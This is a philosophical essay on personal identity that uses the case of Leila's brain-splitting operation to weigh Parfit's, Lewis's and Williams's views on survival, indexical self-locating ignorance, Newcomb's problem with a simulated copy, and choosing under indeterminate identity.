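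The reply "Lefty" has a different problem, which is that no physical or psychological fact favours Lefty over Righty. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, quotes Roderick Chisholm's view that "Will I be Lefty?" and "Will I be Righty?" have "entirely definite answers". If Chisholm is right, the answer depends on some further fact, such as where Leila's soul goes. This oracle doesn't know such facts, so it couldn't give the answer. A better-informed oracle could, but nobody could check its reply, because Lefty and Righty would both remember hearing it and both feel sure of being Leila.

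If "both" means that Lefty and Righty are each numerically identical to Leila, then they are identical to each other, which is impossible because they are in different rooms. "Both" could also mean that the two women together make up Leila, as three crowns make up the Pope's crown. Leila would then have two bodies and a divided mind. This reading is consistent, but it fits poorly with the concept of a person. If Lefty and Righty fought a duel, only one person would be fighting, and if Lefty shot Righty dead, it would be unclear whether this was a murder or a partial suicide.

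In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) holds that none of these replies is true, because our concept of a person doesn't settle the case. He also thinks the question is empty, for the same reason as in the middle of the Combined Spectrum. If we decided to extend the concept to cover fission, he thinks "neither" would be the most convenient description, because picking one woman would be arbitrary and "both" would either break the rules of identity or distort the concept. But convenience wouldn't make that description true, so a truthful oracle would have to reject Leila's question.

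The philosopher Anthony Brueckner found this puzzling, because Parfit's own psychological account requires that nobody else is also continuous with the original person, which seems to make it definitely true that Leila will be neither woman. Parfit answers that people haven't already adopted this rule against branching, and that those who describe fission differently don't misunderstand the word "person". He adds that "neither" is the best description only for someone who already accepts that identity isn't what matters. For anyone else, it wrongly implies that dividing is as bad as dying. Parfit's position is consistent, but it makes the rule a recommendation, when it had seemed to be part of an account of what "same person" means.

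David Lewis thought that more than one person was asking. On his view, a person is a series of stages joined by mental continuity and connectedness. One series runs from Leila's birth to Lefty's death, and another runs from the same birth to Righty's death. They share every stage before the operation. The oracle could reply that two people are speaking, and that a different one will wake up in each room. Lewis hoped to show that mental continuity and identity can both be what matters in survival. On his account, whenever two stages have the right mental relation, some person has both as parts.

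Parfit replies that the conflict remains. Suppose Lefty will die an hour after she wakes up, and Righty will live for forty years. Before the operation, one of Lewis's two people has only hours to live. The forty years belong to someone else who shares her present stage, so if identity is what matters, she is about to lose nearly everything. But her present stage is mentally continuous with all of those years, so if continuity is what matters, she has nearly everything she could want.

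Lewis answered in 1983 that before the operation the two people share all their thoughts, so neither can wish for her own survival alone. They can only wish that "we" survive, and one survivor may be enough to satisfy that. This removes the conflict by changing the wish, since someone who wants to survive doesn't usually mean that somebody else's survival would be enough.

Parfit also objects that Lewis counts two people in Leila's bed because of what will happen later, although nothing about her now distinguishes her from any other single person. If the surgeons cancelled the operation, only one person would have asked the question. Parfit compares Lewis's count to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

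Even if Lewis is right, Leila's question has no determinate answer. Robert Williams (not the Bernard Williams of the torture cases) points out in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* (2014) that the two people are equally good candidates for what "I" refers to before the operation. The rule that "I" refers to whoever says it doesn't settle which one is meant, because both are saying it. Here is what each view implies about three questions Leila might ask.

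| View | Will I survive? | Will I wake up on the left? | Will I wake up in exactly one room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our concept of a person doesn't settle the case. | no determinate answer | no determinate answer | no determinate answer |
| Nobody survives branching. | no | no | no |
| The two women together are Leila. | yes | yes | no |
| A further fact decides. | definite, but unknown to this oracle | definite, but unknown to this oracle | definite, but unknown to this oracle |
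| Two people are asking. | yes | no determinate answer | yes |

### Knowing everything except which one you are

When Lefty wakes up, she keeps her eyes shut for a moment and wonders which room she is in. Her question has a definite answer, and a nurse could tell her. It sounds like the question Leila asked the oracle, but Leila knew exactly where she was when she asked it.

Lewis's two gods, one on the tallest mountain and one on the coldest, have Lefty's problem in an extreme form. Each knows every impersonal truth about their world but doesn't know which god he is. Lewis suggests this may be because each sees every part of the world equally well, and so can't tell where he is looking from.

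No further impersonal description could help the two gods. They live in the same world, so any impersonal sentence is true for both or false for both. But "I live on the tallest mountain" is true when one god thinks it and false when the other does, so it can't be equivalent to any impersonal sentence, however detailed. An oracle could still help by taking one god aside and saying, "You live on the tallest mountain." If it announced this to both gods, it would tell one of them something false.

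The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this kind of ignorance to having a complete map of the world without an arrow marking "you are here". It also gives John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, who has lost his memory and is lost in the library at Stanford. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he doesn't realise that he is Lingens or that he is in that library.

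The question "Which one am I?" has an answer for each god because there are two thinkers, and each is already on one of the mountains. Before the operation, Leila has one stream of thought, and nothing in it is tied to one room rather than the other. If a further fact decides where she will wake up, she is ignorant of something, as the gods are. If there is no such fact, she has no hidden fact about her destination to be uncertain about. Before she opens her eyes, Lefty can reasonably have a credence of 0.5 that she is on the left, but it doesn't follow that Leila had a 50% chance of becoming Lefty.

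### A copy inside the predictor

A predictor might put someone in both positions by running an exact copy of her to find out what she will do. This possibility matters in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. Leila sees two closed boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that she would take both. The predictor has played this game hundreds of times and never been wrong.

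Some people would take both boxes, because the money is already there or not, and both boxes together always contain $1,000 more than the one. Others would take one, because people who do get rich. Tossing a coin doesn't avoid the problem. If Leila takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor puts in the million with the same probability, her average winnings are 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars, which is highest when *p* is 1.

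In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that Leila should take one box, and that this doesn't require her to change the past. She could base her choice on anything, such as whether some names she remembers from summer camp have an odd number of letters, so a predictor that could reliably forecast her choice would have to be able to forecast everything else about her. Aaronson concludes that the predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it is another copy of her. The copy also seems to see two boxes, and if it pinches itself to check that it is real, it feels the pinch. Leila therefore can't tell whether she is the original or the copy, and if she is the copy, her choice will determine what the predictor puts in the box.

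Radford Neal (2006) discusses the same view of the problem in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* uses this view to defend taking one box within causal decision theory, under which people should choose according to what their actions cause.

On this reasoning, even a slight suspicion that she is the copy is enough for Leila to take one box. Suppose she wants the original to be as rich as possible, and let *q* be her credence that she is the copy. If she is the copy, taking one box makes the original $1,000,000 richer. If she is the original, taking both boxes makes her $1,000 richer. So she should take one box if 1,000,000*q* is greater than 1,000(1 − *q*), that is, if *q* is greater than 1/1,001.

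But the copy will never spend the money, and the predictor may switch it off as soon as it has chosen. Suppose Leila cares only about money she herself will receive. If she is the copy, she has nothing to gain, and if she is the original, she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. The argument works only if she cares about the original's money even if she is the copy, which Aaronson assumes she does. He also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, and compares Leila and her copy to Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. But those are two names for one man, and if Leila and the copy were one in that sense, she couldn't wonder which of them she was. His argument works better if they are two thinkers, neither of whom can tell which of the two they are, like the gods.

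"Am I the copy?" then has a definite answer whenever one of them asks it. The day before the predictor scans her, Leila might instead ask "Will I be the copy?", which is a question about survival. If survival requires the same brain, the answer is no. If mental continuity with any reliable cause is enough, this is another case of fission, and there may be no answer.

A reader called Wolfgang replied to Aaronson's post, objecting that the predictor only has to forecast one choice, which might depend on a small part of Leila's brain. If Aaronson's solution became famous, it might be enough to check whether she had read it and agreed with it. Aaronson answers that she could still base her choice on any memory or feeling she liked. She could, but the predictor only needs to know what she will actually base it on, and few people would choose by counting the letters in old names. In the study by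 Park and colleagues, a language model matched many of people's survey answers without simulating anyone's brain. It was wrong much more often than this predictor, so a perfect record might require something more detailed, though not necessarily a copy of the whole person.

Even a very detailed simulation might not be conscious. If Leila knew that it wasn't, she could conclude from her own experiences that she was the original, and she would no longer have Aaronson's reason for taking one box. But the simulation would reproduce this reasoning, and if the reasoning led it to choose both boxes, the predictor would leave the million out. The objection therefore undermines Aaronson's explanation of how her choice could affect the contents of the box, but people who take one box would still leave with more money.

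### Paying to spare someone who may not be oneself

Suppose now that only one woman, Zoe, will wake up after Leila's operation, and that the oracle has told Leila it is indeterminate whether Zoe will be Leila. Zoe will be in pain. Leila would pay £300 to avoid such pain herself, and she can prevent Zoe's by paying £100 now. She is entirely selfish and would pay nothing to help a stranger.

| | Leila's loss if Zoe is Leila | Leila's loss if Zoe is someone else |
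|---|---|---|
| She pays £100. | £100 | £100 |
| She pays nothing. | £300 | £0 |

If Leila gives survival half weight, she will count paying nothing as a loss of £150, so she should pay the £100. In general, she should pay if the weight is above one third. She would reason the same way if a coin toss were going to decide whether she or a stranger suffered. But the coin toss would settle who the victim was, whereas Leila already knows everything there is to know about Zoe, so if half is the right weight here, it needs another justification.

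Robert Williams derives a weight from two assumptions, that mental connectedness matters in survival and that identity does too. Following Lewis, he treats different thresholds of connectedness as different precisifications of "same person". Suppose Leila and Zoe are connected with strength 0.7, and Zoe counts as Leila on 70% of the precisifications. If connectedness is what matters, sparing Zoe is worth 0.7 × £300, or £210. If identity is what matters, it is worth £300 multiplied by Leila's credence that Zoe is her. The two values are equal only if her credence is 0.7. On these assumptions, the right weight is the proportion of precisifications on which she survives, so it is a half only when she survives on half of them. Williams says he is agnostic about the assumptions.

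The same rule gives a worse result for fission. Suppose Leila would pay £150 to avoid a pain, and can pay £100 to spare Lefty alone that pain. If two people are asking and each is Leila on half the precisifications, the offer is worth only £75, and she should refuse. But Lefty will have the full set of mental connections with her, so if connectedness is what matters, she should accept. To reach the same conclusion on the view that identity matters, Williams needs a different rule for fission, on which a claim counts as true if it is true on at least one precisification. Leila should then be certain that she is Lefty and certain that she is Righty, but reject the claim that she is both. Williams is willing to use different rules for different kinds of indeterminacy, but others may think this is too much to accept to keep the idea that identity matters.

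If Leila gives survival no weight, she should not pay even a penny to spare Zoe a year of agony. Hartry Field's advice to have a credence of 0 in claims one knows to be indeterminate seems to lead to this conclusion. But Field would also have her give a credence of 0 to the claim that Zoe is someone else, so it is odd for her to act as though that claim were true. Giving survival no weight is odder still in Lewis's version of fission. Leila would have no reason to spare only Lefty or only Righty, but she would have full reason to spare both, because she is definitely one of them.

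In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Robert Williams (2014) develops another view, on which Leila shouldn't average. It is best to pay if Zoe is Leila and best not to if Zoe is someone else. An action is permitted if it is best on at least one precisification, so Leila may do either. Williams adds that she should choose at random, with a chance of paying equal to the proportion of precisifications on which Zoe is Leila. If someone repeatedly wiped her memory and offered her the same choice, she would sometimes pay and sometimes refuse.

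Williams's view rules out compromises. Suppose Leila can also buy a £20 pill that will halve Zoe's pain. If Zoe is Leila, the pill leaves Leila with a loss of £170, and paying the £100 would be better. If Zoe is someone else, Leila has wasted £20. The pill isn't best in either case, so Williams's view rules it out. If Leila instead gives Zoe's pain half weight, the pill counts as a loss of £95 and is the best of the three options.

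Leila is also not permitted to toss a coin to decide whether to pay. The coin gives her an average loss of £200 if Zoe is Leila and £50 if not, and in each case another option is better. Yet she is supposed to choose at random. Williams explains that she makes up her mind when she chooses at random but avoids doing so when she tosses a coin. He admits that this preference for deciding in person is "both intriguing and puzzling".

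The philosopher Adam Elga turned this into an objection. Suppose someone offers Leila £1 to delay her choice by five minutes. She seems to have nothing to lose by waiting. But if she expects to choose at random, waiting looks just like tossing the coin, so the view seems to imply that she shouldn't take the £1. One of Williams's answers is that she should expect to choose rationally later. She would then expect to pay on the precisification where Zoe is Leila and to refuse on the other, so waiting is best on both.

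Her choices must also fit together over time. Suppose Leila pays the £100, and someone then offers to return £50 if she lets the pain go ahead. If Zoe is someone else, this is a good deal. But if Leila accepts, she will have lost £50 without preventing the pain, which is worse than paying nothing, whoever Zoe is. Williams therefore suggests that once she has paid, she should go on acting as though Zoe will be her. On the bolder version of his view, she actually comes to believe it, though she knows that her reason was arbitrary.

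Williams's view explains how Leila can act when neither fear nor relief is clearly appropriate. But it strangely implies that her decision doesn't depend on how much is at stake. If Zoe is Leila on half the precisifications, Leila has the same chance of refusing to pay whether Zoe faces a toothache or a lifetime of torture, and whether preventing it costs £100 or a penny. Giving survival some intermediate weight avoids this, because a large enough pain will always outweigh a small payment.

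### Whether Leila needs an answer

All these ways of choosing assume that Leila should care whether Zoe will be her. Parfit denies this with an argument from fission. If the surgeons transplanted only the left half of Leila's brain, Lefty would be Leila, and Leila would have everything that matters in survival. A successful second transplant doesn't change the relation between Leila and Lefty, who still has the same half of the brain and the same memories, so the relation still contains what matters. But it isn't true that the relation is identity, either because Leila is neither woman or because there is no true answer. Parfit concludes that identity can't be what matters. Either reason is enough for his argument, so he can answer Brueckner's complaint that it depends on indeterminacy.

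Uzquiano presents identity as the right kind of psychological continuity and connectedness plus uniqueness, where uniqueness only means that nobody else has the same relation to Leila. It is hard to see how the absence of another woman in another room could be worth as much as Leila's life. Parfit allows that dividing might be slightly worse than ordinary survival. He says someone might also think that being married twice can't be quite as good as being married once, but that it would be absurd to claim that it amounts to staying single.

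Mark Johnston accepts that Leila's relation to each woman contains what matters, but denies that this makes identity unimportant. In his view, that would follow only if she were definitely neither of them. Parfit replies that if it matters greatly whether Leila is definitely dead, it should also matter whether she is definitely alive. Since Johnston agrees that she loses nothing important by not definitely being alive, his distinction is hard to defend.

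Someone who believes in souls can reject an earlier step in Parfit's argument. If Leila's soul goes to Righty, then Lefty is a stranger with Leila's memories, and Leila's relation to Lefty lacks the one thing that matters. Parfit's argument is much stronger for someone who thinks survival consists only in physical and psychological connections, because she can't point to anything Lefty is missing.

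If Parfit is right, Leila can stop asking the oracle whether Zoe will be her and ask instead how strongly Zoe will be connected to her. She can then decide how much to pay based on the answer. If the connections have half their full strength, sparing Zoe is worth £150. Half weight gave the same figure, but Leila can now reach it without any credence about whether she will survive.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary lives, because connections also weaken with age. At eighty, Leila may have few of her present hopes, plans and loves. Parfit accepts that it can't be irrational for her to care less about that distant time because of this. He doesn't say that saving for old age is any less in her self-interest, which gives equal weight to every part of a life, but he thinks self-interest matters less than people suppose. Many people will find this harder to believe about future pain than about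 saving for a pension. An old woman's toothache doesn't hurt less because she has forgotten what she wanted at thirty, and Zoe's pain won't hurt less for that kind of reason either.
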